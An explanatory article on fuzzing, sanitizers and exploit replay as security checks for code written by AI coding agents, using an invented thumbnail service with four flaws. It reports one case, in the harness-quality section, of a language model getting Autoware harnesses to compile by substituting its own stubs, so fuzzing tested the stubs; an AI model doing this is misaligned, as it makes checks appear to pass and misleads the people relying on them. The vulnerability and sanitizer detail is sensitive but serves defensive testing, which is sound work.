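# Fuzzing, sanitizers and exploit replay as security checks on code written by AI agents

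## What a dynamic security check is, and what its verdict means

AI coding agents are programs that use a large language model to read a software repository, edit its files and run commands in it. They now write much of the code that companies ship. Google attributes 75% of its new code to agents, according to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). Functional tests check whether this code does its job, but not whether an attacker can abuse it. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran the agent OpenCode with the model GPT-5.4 on 186 Python tasks in existing repositories. Its changes passed the functional tests on 93.01% of the tasks but the security tests on only 28.49%.

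A dynamic security check tests code by running it and observing whether something goes wrong. Three methods matter most here. Coverage-guided fuzzing mutates inputs automatically and keeps those that reach new parts of the program. Sanitizers are extra instructions, usually inserted by the compiler, that report memory errors and similar faults while the program runs. Exploit replay runs a prepared attack against new code to see whether the attack still works.

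Static analysis is the main alternative to dynamic checks. Tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep read the source code and flag code that matches patterns of known mistakes. This takes few resources and needs no database or user input to be in place, which is one of the reasons *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) uses it. But a static tool misses insecure code that matches none of its rules, as *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) points out, and it cannot observe an attack succeeding. Its findings also don't come with an input that anyone can run again, as dynamic findings do.

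### A thumbnail service with four flaws

In this invented example, an agent has written a small web service that lets users log in, upload pictures and get thumbnails back. A web API in Python receives each file and passes it to an image decoder in C, which turns the file into pixels in memory. The service passes its functional tests but has four security flaws.

The decoder reads the width and height from the file's header and reserves four bytes per pixel:

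```c
int32_t size = width * height * 4;
uint8_t *pixels = malloc(size);
if (!pixels) return NULL;
```

A signed 32-bit integer can hold at most 2^31 − 1. For a picture of 32,768 × 32,768 pixels, the product is 2^15 × 2^15 × 2^2 = 2^32, which does not fit. The C standard calls this "undefined behaviour", but ordinary machines keep only the lowest 32 bits, which are all zero. The decoder therefore requests a buffer of zero bytes and writes the first pixel out of bounds. Real decoders contain similar bugs. Corgea's *OpenEXR* reproduces a bug from a 2026 advisory for the image library of that name. The product of a row number and a row width overflows an integer, the pointer wraps round to an address before the buffer, and the decoder copies pixels there.

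The second flaw is in the loop that fills the buffer:

```c
uint8_t *p = pixels;
for (int32_t i = 0; i < height; i++)
    for (int32_t j = 0; j < width; j++, p += 4)
        if (fread(p, 1, 4, file) < 4)
            return pixels;   /* file ended early */
return pixels;
```

If the file stops halfway, the decoder returns the whole buffer anyway. The second half still holds whatever was in that memory before, possibly part of another user's picture. Yahoo Mail had a flaw with this effect in 2017. In *bleed continues* (2017), the security researcher Chris Evans describes mailing himself an 18-byte image file that specified a canvas of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels but contained no drawing commands. Yahoo's preview server never crashed and sent back a picture made of leftover memory, in one case with the remains of a human face.

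The other two flaws are in the web API. It stores an upload under the name that the user's software supplies:

```python
upload = request.files["image"]
upload.save(os.path.join(UPLOAD_DIR, upload.filename))
```

In a file path, `../` means "one folder up", so an upload named `../settings.py` lands outside the upload folder, where it may overwrite part of the service. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weakness types, lists this as CWE-22, path traversal.

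Finally, the API returns stored pictures by number:

```python
@app.get("/images/<int:id>")
def get_image(id):
    require_login()
    return send_file(find_image(id).path)
```

The function checks that the user is logged in but not that they own the image, so a user whose picture is number 41 can ask for number 42 and get a stranger's. This is an authorization flaw, because it lets a user read something they have no right to.

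### The four parts of a check

Any dynamic check on this service needs a build of the program, inputs, a harness and an oracle.

The build is the program that runs, meaning one version of the source code with particular compiler options, libraries and settings. These details can determine whether a flaw has any visible effect. Yahoo's preview server reserved 4 megabytes for that empty canvas. Yahoo evidently wasn't using the default settings on 64-bit Linux, because under those a request of that size gets fresh memory full of zeros, and the same 18 bytes would have leaked nothing of interest.

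An input to the decoder is a string of bytes, and an input to the web API is a series of requests. A fuzzer may generate the input, or a person or language model may write it to target one weakness. An input or script that triggers a particular vulnerability is called a proof of concept (PoC).

The harness is the code that connects the fuzzer to the library. A decoder is a library function that can't run by itself, so somebody has to write a small program that takes the fuzzer's bytes, calls the library's functions in a sensible order, handles errors and frees the memory afterwards. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, stress that the harness determines which functions run, how deep into the code the inputs get, and whether a crash comes from the library or from the harness itself. They audited 586 harnesses in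 OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, and found 53 defects, of which maintainers have confirmed 45.

An oracle is the rule that decides from an observed run whether something went wrong. A crash is the simplest oracle, since it needs no description of what the program should do. Fuzzers mostly rely on crashes, hangs and sanitizer reports, and can miss errors in meaning that produce none of these signals, as *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes. Other oracles need some outside authority. For example, whether a user may see a given picture depends on the service's rules, which somebody has to supply. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) propose asking what one would point to in defence of any verdict.

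Le and colleagues measured how much the choice of oracle matters by applying different oracles to the same program runs. The programs and test inputs came from CWEval, a benchmark of 119 security-critical tasks, and the correct verdicts were known. An oracle that reacted only to memory-error crashes and sanitizer reports missed 31.66% of the violations. Adding 21 detectors, each for the visible trace of a particular kind of weakness, reduced the share missed to 2.62%. Because the test inputs were already supplied, these figures don't measure how hard it is to find an attack.

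### Why a failure shows more than a pass

A check fails if at least one of its inputs leads to a run that the oracle flags, and it passes if none does. Passing is much weaker than being secure, which means that no input, in any state of the service, leads to any kind of violation. One working attack shows that the service is insecure, but a list of failed attacks cannot prove it secure, because the list always covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. There are 2^144 (about 2 × 10^43) possible files of exactly 18 bytes, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 7 × 10^29 years.

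Sun and colleagues therefore describe the share of programs that pass security tests as an upper bound on the share that are secure. If 60% of a model's programs pass, at most 60% are secure, provided the tests raise no false alarms. How far the true share falls below that bound depends on the attacks used. *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write new exploits for the 28 web applications of BaxBench, a benchmark whose original exploits came from human experts, and ran both sets against the same generated programs. The new set marked more than twice as many programs insecure as the experts' set did. However, among 2,227 functionally correct programs, the new set passed 164 that the experts' exploits had broken, mostly because it did not explicitly check for passwords stored as plain text.

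One flaw can also hide another. One of Sun and colleagues' test applications protected credentials badly, but the test for that flaw did not report it, because a missing authorization check already exposed the data.

Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, concludes that an automated attacker's failure to find an exploit is weak evidence that none exists, since "not found" often means "not reached". The defender's tool has a fixed budget and must not damage anything, while a real attacker can concentrate on one target for as long as it takes. This argument is persuasive for an open-ended search through a large program, but less so for a narrow claim. If a recorded attack used to work and now reaches the same code without effect, that is good evidence that this attack no longer works. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report*, test narrow claims. They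 keep each task small and try several attack strategies on it where they can, but they still call a pass evidence under their own threat model rather than proof.

### False alarms, misses and runs that decide nothing

A check gives a false positive when it reports a flaw that the code does not have, and a false negative when it misses a flaw that is there.

A crash proves a flaw in the program only if the harness used the program correctly, and automatically written harnesses often do not. In a comparison in *FuzzAgent* (2026), between 94% and nearly 100% of the crashes from three earlier harness generators were false alarms. Automated sorting of crashes brought FuzzAgent's own rate down to 20.31%. The cause is usually a simple mistake. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) describes harnesses that called internal functions before the library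 was ready for them, or passed the wrong buffer size. Maintainers sometimes disagree about what counts as a flaw. *MASFuzzer* (2026) reports that the developers of the C library libtiff saw value in guarding against null pointers that make it crash, while those of another, libass, held the caller responsible.

Prepared exploits do better, at least where success leaves an unmistakable trace. Von Arx and colleagues inspected all 71 of their generated security tests for BaxBench and found one unsound. But they left out attacks that exhaust memory or processor time, because these often penalized programs over limits that nobody had specified. An exploit script can also fake success, for instance by opening a secret file itself and reporting a leak. Le and colleagues discard a script unless the record of the run shows that the code under test produced the suspicious behaviour. In their repository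 experiments, this and related rules removed 11.39% of the generated scripts.

Any of the four parts can cause a false negative. The build can hide the effect, the inputs can miss the one that triggers the bug, the harness can fail to reach the faulty line, or the oracle can check for a different effect. When Sheng and colleagues repaired the faulty harnesses from their audit, they exposed two bugs that the harnesses had been masking. One was an out-of-bounds read in the encryption library OpenSSL that was more than 25 years old.

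If the build fails or the attack never reaches its target, the run is inconclusive, and the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the code is secure. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) recorded such cases separately. A language model identified 394 suspected weaknesses in Python files that two static tools had passed, and an agent then tried to exploit each one inside an isolated container.

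| Verdict | What the runs showed | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A successful attack | 120 |
| Partial | Signs of the weakness, but no complete attack | 20 |
| Not triggered | Several attempts, no evidence of an attack | 208 |
| Inconclusive | No reliable test under the available conditions | 46 |

A pass-or-fail report would count the last two rows together as 254 passes, although nearly a fifth of them had no reliable test. According to the study, a "not triggered" verdict does not show that the code is safe either. Some "confirmed" verdicts are also open to doubt, because the same model proposed the weaknesses and judged the attacks on them.

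### Where agent code meets these checks

A dynamic security check can serve as a gate before a change enters the shared code base. Google (2021) released ClusterFuzzLite, which fuzzes proposed changes to find bugs before developers merge them. A gate must either accept or block each change, so it needs a rule for inconclusive runs. If it treated them as passes, it would accept a change whose build had failed.

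A check can also guide repair. Le and colleagues' system, FALCON, gives the agent the attacking script, a record of what the program did, and an explanation of why that counts as a violation. The agent then revises the code, for up to five rounds.

The third use is as a score, for comparing models or for training them. Here a security test alone is not enough, since a decoder that rejects every file is safe and useless. Chen and colleagues run the functional tests first and attack only the programs that pass, which also keeps build errors from looking like security results. The usual measure is the correct-and-secure rate, the share of solutions that pass both kinds of test. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*, define a general form for N tasks with up to k attempts at each:

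J@k = (number of tasks where at least one attempt passes both kinds of test) / N

With k = 1, this is the correct-and-secure rate. The same attempt has to be both correct and secure, so a working but insecure solution and a secure but broken one both count as failures. Averaging separate scores for correctness and security would not show how often the same attempt passed both.

Scoring rules also differ in how they treat inconclusive runs. Sun and colleagues count a change that does not build as a failure. When Le and colleagues train a model with FALCON, code loses its security reward only if a crash or one of the 21 detectors shows a violation, so a program that no valid attack reached gets the full reward. They chose this rule because repeated false alarms would push the model towards over-cautious code that works less well.

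## How coverage-guided fuzzing searches for inputs that break a program

Someone who checks agent code often has no attack ready and does not know where the code is weak. Fuzzing can supply the inputs. A blind fuzzer runs the program on random data and waits for a crash, whereas a coverage-guided one builds on the inputs that reached new code. Two popular tools for C and C++ are AFL++, the successor to American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), and libFuzzer, which comes with the Clang compiler. Both run a version of this loop:

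```text
corpus = the seed inputs
seen   = all branches that the seeds take
repeat until time runs out:
    seed          = choose(corpus)
    input         = mutate(seed)
    trace, report = run(program, input)
    if report shows a crash, a hang or a sanitizer error:
        save input as a finding
    else if trace contains a branch that is not in seen:
        add input to corpus
        add the new branches to seen
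```

The mutations are crude. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an old account of AFL that its maintainers now mark as outdated, lists bit flips, additions of small integers, insertions of boundary values such as 0 or the largest signed integer, and splices of two inputs. None of these depends on what the program does with the bytes. The rule for which inputs to keep directs the search. It has been hard to improve results with more sophisticated mutations. In *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) tested fuzzers that use a neural network to predict which bytes to change. Over more than 11 years of processor time, ordinary coverage-guided fuzzers almost always did better.

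### What counts as new coverage

A program consists of basic blocks, which are stretches of code that run from start to end without a jump. An edge is a step from one block to the next. The compiler adds a few instructions that record these steps. In AFL's original scheme, every block has a random number, and the added code does this:

```c
shared_mem[cur_location ^ prev_location]++;
prev_location = cur_location >> 1;
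```

The `^` combines the numbers of the current and previous blocks into a position in a 64-kilobyte table, and the counter at that position goes up by one. The shift in the second line keeps a step from A to B distinct from a step from B to A. Recording these steps, called edges, gives more information than recording only which blocks ran. For example, the runs A→B→C→D→E and A→B→D→C→E visit the same five blocks, but only the second contains a step from B to D.

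The table also records roughly how often each edge ran. AFL sorts the counts into eight ranges (1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more) and treats a move into a new range as new coverage. In the thumbnail decoder's inner loop, a five-pixel and a six-pixel picture fall in the same range, while an eight-pixel picture reaches a new one. This lets the fuzzer work towards long loops without storing an input for every possible length.

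If two edges share a counter, the fuzzer may discard an input that reached a new edge. By AFL's own estimate, such collisions affect about 3.5% of edges in a program with 5,000 branches, such as the image library libpng, and 14% in one with 20,000, such as the database SQLite. The default instrumentation in AFL++ now avoids them.

AFL's developers measured how much coverage feedback helps when fuzzing GNU patch, a tool that applies lists of changes to files. Their only seed was a dummy text file.

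| What the fuzzer treated as progress | Edges reached | Best input it produced |
|---|---|---|
| (seed file alone) | 163 | |
| Nothing (blind, similar number of runs) | 265 | First four bytes of a valid patch |
| New blocks | 1,130 | An almost valid patch |
| New edges | 2,070 | A patch with one change |
| New edges and new count ranges | 2,597 | A patch with four changes |

The exact ratios mean little because they come from a single session on one program. But the guided fuzzer produced working patches without any description of what a patch looks like, while the blind fuzzer barely got past the start of the file format.

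### Matching a four-byte constant

Many file formats start with a "magic number", a fixed constant that identifies them. Suppose the thumbnail decoder rejected every file that didn't begin with the four bytes `THMB`. Suppose also that the fuzzer already changes the right positions and draws each new byte at random from the 256 possible values.

A blind fuzzer has to get all four bytes right at once. The chance is 1 in 256^4, so it needs about 4.3 billion tries on average, which takes about 50 days at a thousand runs per second.

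If the decoder instead compares one byte at a time, with a separate branch for each, the program takes a new edge as soon as the first byte is right. The fuzzer keeps that input and continues from it. Each byte takes 256 tries on average, so the whole four-byte constant takes 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, or about a second.

The number of tries also depends on how many positions the fuzzer chooses among, though much less than on coverage feedback. For a program that crashes on the string "bad!", *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* gives 2^12 = 4,096 tries with feedback, which fits a fuzzer that must also pick the right one of four positions each time. With n positions, the total is about n × 256 × 4, or 102,400 for a 100-byte file. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the fuzzer always works on its most advanced input.

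Real programs often compare all four bytes in one instruction, so three correct bytes lead to the same branch as none, and the fuzzer is back to 2^32 tries. AFL++ can have the compiler split such a comparison into single-byte steps. Its CmpLog feature can also trace comparisons. If the program has just compared `ABCD` with `THMB`, the fuzzer looks for `ABCD` in its input and writes `THMB` in its place. This finds the position and the value together, often within a few tries, but it fails if the program transforms the bytes before comparing them.

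LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual for that fuzzer, describes another remedy, the value profile. The fuzzer counts how many bits differ between the two sides of a comparison and treats each new count as new coverage. Say 16 of the 32 bits are wrong and every mutation flips one of the 32 at random. With d wrong bits left, an improvement takes 32/d tries on average, so the constant takes

32 × (1/16 + 1/15 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 108 tries.

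The cost is a program that may run at half speed and a corpus that may grow several times larger.

A simpler technique is to give the fuzzer a dictionary, which is a list of useful byte strings, such as SQL keywords or the section names of an image format, that it inserts whole into inputs. AFL++ can also build a dictionary automatically from the constants in a program's comparisons.

Coverage-guided fuzzing struggles with checksums. The PNG image format stores one for every section of a file, so almost any mutation makes the file invalid. LLVM suggests a special build for fuzzing that leaves such checks out. The fuzzer then tests a slightly different program from the one that ships, so any crash needs to be confirmed on the real build, using a file with correct checksums.

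### Which inputs the fuzzer starts from, and which it picks next

LLVM recommends a seed corpus that mixes valid and invalid inputs, such as a range of small images for a graphics library. Without any seeds, libFuzzer starts from an empty input and by default never generates one longer than 4,096 bytes. The choice of seeds can determine whether a fuzzer finds a bug. Sheng and colleagues took 14 fuzzers, across four projects, that had found no crashes and reran them with seeds generated for each target. They found five more real bugs.

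A corpus soon holds thousands of inputs, called seeds, and the fuzzer must divide its time among them. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing As Markov Chain* uses the term "energy" for the number of times the fuzzer mutates a seed. Most mutated inputs take the same few paths through a program, so the paper proposes giving more energy to seeds on rarely used paths. AFL++ includes schedules that assign energy this way.

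The older method, from AFL, prioritises short seeds that run quickly. *Toward Unbiased Multiple-Target Fuzzing with Path Diversity* (2023) describes how AFL++ records the best seed for each edge. From these, AFL picks a favoured set that still covers every known edge but is usually five to ten times smaller than the corpus. While some favoured seeds have not yet been fuzzed, AFL skips 99% of the others.

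A developer can also mark in the source code what should count as progress, for instance a character's position in a computer game. In *AIJon* (2026), a language model wrote such hints for programs with known vulnerabilities. With these hints, the fuzzer triggered bugs faster in 16 cases and more slowly in 18. Hints from human experts did about equally well, so the weakness probably lies in the method more than in the model.

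### A harness for the thumbnail decoder

A minimal libFuzzer harness for the thumbnail decoder needs only a few lines:

```c
#include <stdint.h>
#include <stdio.h>
#include <stdlib.h>

uint8_t *decode(FILE *file);          /* the agent's decoder */

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (size == 0) return 0;
    FILE *file = fmemopen((void *)data, size, "r");
    if (!file) return 0;
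    uint8_t *pixels = decode(file);
    free(pixels);
    fclose(file);
    return 0;
}
```

`fmemopen` makes the fuzzer's bytes look like an open file. LibFuzzer calls the harness repeatedly within one process, which saves the time of restarting the program for each input. The harness therefore has to accept any input and never exit, and it should behave the same way each time it gets the same bytes. It also has to free each picture, or memory would eventually run out.

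The fuzzer reaches the integer overflow easily because width and height are ordinary bytes in the file. If it sets the width to the largest signed integer, the product overflows for any height except zero. An integer overflow sanitizer reports this immediately.

If the sanitizer detects only out-of-bounds writes, the fuzzer has to find a more specific file. The product must wrap around to a buffer size smaller than the pixel data after the eight-byte header, which is at most 4,088 bytes without seeds. The picture of 32,768 × 32,768 pixels meets this condition because its buffer has zero bytes. Coverage gives little guidance toward such a file because no branch in the code depends on whether the product wrapped, so the fuzzer relies on its boundary values and luck.

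Files that stop halfway are even easier to produce, so the fuzzer will run the faulty `return pixels` almost from the start. But returning leftover memory doesn't crash the program. MemorySanitizer tracks memory that the program never filled and reports it only when the program uses it, for instance to choose a branch. This harness discards the picture without reading it, so MemorySanitizer won't report the flaw however long the fuzzer runs.

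The path traversal and the missing owner check are in the Python code, which the harness never calls.

A harness can also make parts of the library unreachable. *FuzzAgent* gives an example from the compression library zlib. A harness called the function `deflate`, so that function counted as covered. But the harness never called `deflateSetHeader` first, so no input could reach the code that writes an optional header.

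### Structured inputs and web APIs

Byte mutations work well on compact binary formats but less well on source code for a JavaScript engine or a compiler, where changing one character usually causes a syntax error and the parser rejects the whole input. AFL's developers report that dictionaries and coverage feedback together can rebuild much of the syntax of JavaScript, SQL or XML. A grammar-based fuzzer starts with syntax rules, such as "an expression is a number, or two expressions joined by a plus sign". It mutates an input by replacing one expression with another, so the result still parses.

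Language models can write such inputs directly. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes work in which model-written programs served as seeds for compiler fuzzers and exposed unknown bugs in GCC and LLVM. The fuzzers flagged a possible bug when compilers disagreed on the same program. This check can reveal wrong output as well as crashes.

Web APIs have another kind of structure, because a request may depend on an earlier one. A user can't fetch a picture from the thumbnail service before somebody has uploaded it. Many services publish an OpenAPI description, a file that lists their addresses, parameters and response formats. RESTler, a fuzzer from Microsoft Research, uses this file to infer which requests produce values that others need. For the thumbnail service, it would upload a picture, take the number from the response and use it in a download. Schemathesis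 generates valid and invalid values from the declared types and checks whether the responses match the description. EvoMaster evolves whole sequences of requests. It can measure coverage inside the server for Java services, but for others it relies on the responses alone.

The usual oracle for all three is a server error, a response with a status code of 500 or above. This oracle is a poor fit for the thumbnail service. If a fuzzer requests picture 999, which does not exist, and `find_image` returns nothing, the attempt to read its `path` raises an exception and the server responds with status 500. The fuzzer then reports a mostly harmless bug. If it requests a stranger's picture, the server sends the picture with status 200, as the service's description specifies. An upload named `../settings.py` may also succeed without a server error. RESTler also checks some security rules, such as that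 a deleted item can no longer be fetched, but such rules have to come from outside the service's description.

### Other languages, and fuzzing as a service

Go has had a fuzzer in its standard tools since version 1.18. Rust's cargo-fuzz, Python's Atheris and Java's Jazzer all build on libFuzzer. These languages prevent most memory errors, so their fuzzers mainly find uncaught exceptions, endless loops and exhausted memory. An attacker can use any of these to bring a service down, but seldom to take it over. Jazzer also has detectors for some attacks that don't crash a program, such as command injection.

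Google's OSS-Fuzz covers more than 1,000 open-source projects. Each project supplies a build script, harnesses and preferably seeds and dictionaries. The service regularly rebuilds the code, runs the fuzzers and sends crashes to the maintainers. It had reported more than 50,000 bugs by 2026, according to *FuzzAgent*. A failed build leaves the newest code untested, and the same paper cites a study in which about 9% of OSS-Fuzz builds failed (91,240 of 968,922).

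Each harness needs one build per sanitizer, so the number of programs to run grows quickly. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's entry in a US government contest for automatic bug-finding. The contest used harnesses in the OSS-Fuzz style, and the login server Dropbear alone had 17 of them. With three sanitizers, that made more than 50 binaries. The team's system also used language models to write inputs meant to trigger particular bugs. It added the inputs that failed to the fuzzer's corpus, because an input that nearly triggers a bug often makes a good seed.

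### Fuzzing programs that a model has written

Most fuzzing research uses established libraries that people wrote. In *SAFuzz*, Yang, Inani and colleagues (2026) fuzzed programs written by a language model. They had a coding agent solve 96 programming puzzles in Java, each from 12 prompts, which produced 1,152 programs. Six of the prompts deliberately induced bugs, for instance by suggesting a slow algorithm or a number type that was too small. The puzzles' official tests determined which programs were buggy. The researchers used half of the programs to train their system and the other half, 336 buggy and 240 clean, to test it.

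A language model writes the harnesses for Jazzer. It takes the permitted range of inputs from the puzzle's text and adds checks for crashes, time-outs, overflow and outputs that change between identical runs. SAFuzz then estimates how likely each program is to be buggy, using six measures of code complexity and eight risk scores from a language model. It skips programs with estimates below 30% and divides the fuzzing time among the others in proportion to their estimates. If three programs with estimates of 80%, 40% and 20% share 120 seconds, they get 80, 40 and 0 seconds.

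Yang and colleagues compared this with giving every program equal time and with GreenFuzz, an earlier method that estimates risk from code measurements alone. They also compared it with ChatUniTest, which uses a model to write ordinary unit tests. All the fuzzing methods used the same harnesses.

| Method | Buggy programs found, of 336 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fuzzing time | 245 (73%) | 336.5 |
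| GreenFuzz | 232 (69%) | 242.9 |
| SAFuzz | 226 (67%) | 141.3 |
| ChatUniTest | 163 (49%) | 68.6 |
| SAFuzz and ChatUniTest | 267 (79%) | 148.1 |

SAFuzz took less than half the time of equal fuzzing but found 19 fewer bugs, partly because 33 of the 231 programs it skipped were buggy. Unit tests more than made up for this loss because they compare a program's answer with the expected one, so they can catch wrong answers that trigger none of the fuzzer's oracles.

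Even with equal time for every program, 91 buggy programs passed. The published accuracy of 76.7% implies that 288 of the 576 test programs passed, so nearly a third of those that passed were buggy. This share would be lower for ordinary agent code, since more than half of the test programs were buggy. The experiment also provides little evidence about security, because its bugs were mostly slow algorithms and wrong answers in short, self-contained programs, and the prompts had asked for many of these bugs.

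### How well models write harnesses

The best systems now write harnesses that cover about as much code as human-written ones. QuartetFuzz, the generator that Sheng and colleagues built alongside their audit of OSS-Fuzz harnesses, checks each harness against four requirements before fuzzing starts. The harness must have no bugs of its own, call the library's functions in a permitted order, use public functions instead of internal ones where possible, and test code that an attacker could plausibly reach. In a test on 100 targets, its harnesses covered 17.7% of lines on average, the same as the human-written originals. Two earlier generators using the same language model, OSS-Fuzz-Gen and PromeFuzz, reached 10.8% and 12.5%.

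| Harness generator | Usable harnesses, of 100 |
|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 64 |
| PromeFuzz | 74 |
| QuartetFuzz | 96 |

Many crashes under model-written harnesses are still false alarms. *CKGFuzzer* (2024) attributed 168 of its 199 distinct crashes to harnesses that misused the library. The system in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* triggered 43 false crashes and 15 true positives. When Sheng and colleagues ran QuartetFuzz on 23 real projects, 44 of 81 sanitizer crashes were caused by the harness, despite earlier checks. They filtered these out before reporting any bugs. Maintainers rejected only 2 of their 42 bug reports, and 11 were still awaiting review.

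Such false crashes can look like real bugs. In an example from *FuzzAgent*, a harness for the video library libaom let the fuzzer choose between two image formats but always reserved memory for the one with smaller colour planes. When the fuzzer chose the other, the encoder read past the end of the buffer. The sanitizer located the error deep in libaom's code, and an earlier system mistook it for a bug in the library. Better models help. *FuzzAgent* replayed 20 of its false alarms with a newer model, which correctly attributed 14 to the harness.

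Fuzzing results also vary by chance with the harnesses used, and rerunning the same harnesses doesn't reveal this variation. In *FuzzAgent*'s tests, branch coverage varied by about 10% between independently generated sets of harnesses, but by only 1.3% between repeated runs of the same set.

A harness that misses its target is harder to notice than one that reports false crashes, because it gives no sign of failure. QuartetFuzz runs the harness in a debugger to check whether it reaches the intended function. When Sheng and colleagues switched off this check and its companion crash test, 12 more harnesses compiled and ran without reaching their targets, and no other part of the system detected the failures.

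Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) met this problem on a much larger scale in *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles*. They had two small open-weight models write 2,960 harnesses for Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars. When a harness did not compile, the model received the error messages and tried again. One of the models often got harnesses to compile by replacing the missing parts of Autoware with stubs, simple stand-ins it wrote itself. Of the 652 harnesses that ran in the fuzzer, 37 crashed, all in stubs. The other 615 finished without a crash, but most of them had tested stubs instead of Autoware.

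## How sanitizers detect memory errors and undefined behaviour

A fuzzer saves an input as a finding only if the run shows some sign of failure, and many memory errors show none. *RootSink* (2026) notes that reading past a buffer or using freed memory does not always crash an ordinary build. The processor stops a program only when it touches a page of memory, usually 4,096 bytes, that the operating system has not given it. A C program can read and overwrite almost anything within its own pages.

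The thumbnail decoder requests zero bytes of memory for the picture of 32,768 × 32,768 pixels. The standard allocator on 64-bit Linux always provides at least 24 bytes, so writing the first six pixels does no damage, and a file that ends there causes no crash. Decoding a longer file overwrites the allocator's records or other nearby data. The program may then crash much later, in unrelated code, or not at all.

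A sanitizer reports a memory error or undefined behaviour as soon as it detects it in a running program. The compiler inserts checks into the program and links it with a runtime library that keeps the records those checks need. The Clang compiler has four main sanitizers: AddressSanitizer (ASan) for accesses outside live objects, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) for undefined operations such as signed integer overflow, MemorySanitizer (MSan) for uses of uninitialized memory, and ThreadSanitizer (TSan) for data races between threads.

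### AddressSanitizer

ASan records which bytes the program may currently use in a separate area called shadow memory, where one byte describes eight bytes of the program's memory. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues (2012) explain in *AddressSanitizer* that one byte is enough because allocators usually return addresses divisible by eight. The usable bytes in a group of eight therefore come first, so the group has only nine possible states, from none usable to all eight.

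| Shadow byte | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | All eight bytes are usable |
| 1 to 7 | Only the first 1 to 7 bytes are usable |
| Negative | No byte is usable; the value gives the reason, such as freed memory |

A simple formula gives the position of the shadow byte:

shadow address = (address >> 3) + offset

The shift by three bits divides the address by eight, and the offset is a constant that moves the result into a region reserved for the shadow. Before a read or write of one, two or four bytes, the compiler inserts this check:

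```c
k = *shadow_address;
if (k != 0 && (addr & 7) + access_size > k)
    report_and_crash(addr);
```

The expression `addr & 7` gives the position within the group, from 0 to 7. If a program allocates 13 bytes, they fill one group and the first five bytes of the next, so the two shadow bytes are 0 and 5. A 4-byte read at offset 12 starts at position 4 of the second group, so the check computes 4 + 4 = 8, which is more than 5, and reports the read. A 4-byte read at offset 8 gives 0 + 4 = 4 and passes. Without ASan, the read at offset 12 would usually return one byte of data and three bytes of padding without an error.

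To catch overflows, ASan replaces `malloc` with a version that puts an unusable "redzone" of at least 32 bytes between neighbouring allocations. The compiler also puts redzones around local and global variables. When the program frees an allocation, ASan marks all of its memory as unusable and holds it in a quarantine, a queue of 256 megabytes by default, before allowing its reuse. While the memory is there, a stale pointer to it leads to an area that ASan's shadow memory records as freed.

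ASan catches the decoder's integer overflow once a suitable file contains a whole pixel. The decoder reads the pixel with `fread`, a function in the system's C library that has no inserted checks. ASan's runtime intercepts common library functions and checks the memory they use. ASan's report points to the `fread` call, although the mistake is in the multiplication some lines earlier. *RootSink* calls the bad access the "sink" and the earlier mistake the "root cause". A patch at the reported line can leave the root cause in place.

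Serebryany and colleagues used AddressSanitizer to test the Chromium browser for ten months and found over 300 previously unknown bugs, 210 of which were uses of freed heap memory. False alarms are rare. LLVM's current manual, *AddressSanitizer*, tells readers who suspect one to look again, though it warns that a check on C++ containers can report a false error if only part of the program is instrumented.

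### What AddressSanitizer misses

ASan checks whether an address is usable, but it does not know which object a pointer should stay within. An access that goes out of bounds and lands in other usable memory passes the check. This can happen inside a single object:

```c
struct user { char name[16]; int is_admin; };
```

Writing a 17th character to `name` changes `is_admin`. There is no redzone between the two fields because the program allocated them as one object.

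An access can also jump over a redzone. If a program allocates 100 bytes for `a` and 1,000 bytes for `b`, a write to `a[500]` may land inside `b`. *PTSan* (Davis, Lahtinen and Gordon, 2026) shows this with a critical flaw in the image library ImageMagick. An attacker could move the write position far beyond the end of a buffer, and the library then enlarged the buffer by too little. With only modest adjustments for ASan's memory layout, the researchers steered the write into another live object, and ASan did not report it.

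In tests on MSET, an independent test suite for such tools, ASan caught 70 of 90 linear overflows, which run outward from a buffer without skipping anything, but none of the jumps into another live object. It also caught 8 of 16 uses of memory after its lifetime had ended. ASan's quarantine only postpones the reuse of freed memory. In an example from Serebryany and colleagues, a program frees one megabyte, then allocates and frees another 256 megabytes. This empties the quarantine queue, so the next allocation may get the original megabyte, and a stale pointer to it would then look valid.

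More rarely, ASan misses some accesses that start in bounds and end out of bounds. If a program reads or writes a 4-byte number at offset 6 of an 8-byte array, the access covers bytes 6 to 9, and the last two are out of bounds. ASan misses the error because it checks only the shadow byte for the first 8-byte group, which is 0. Serebryany and colleagues did not fix this because every fix they considered slowed down ordinary accesses.

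ASan can miss errors in programs that reserve more memory than they need. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a bug in the font library FreeType. A debugger showed the program using a point outside the current character's data, but ASan reported nothing because the point was still inside the allocated memory.

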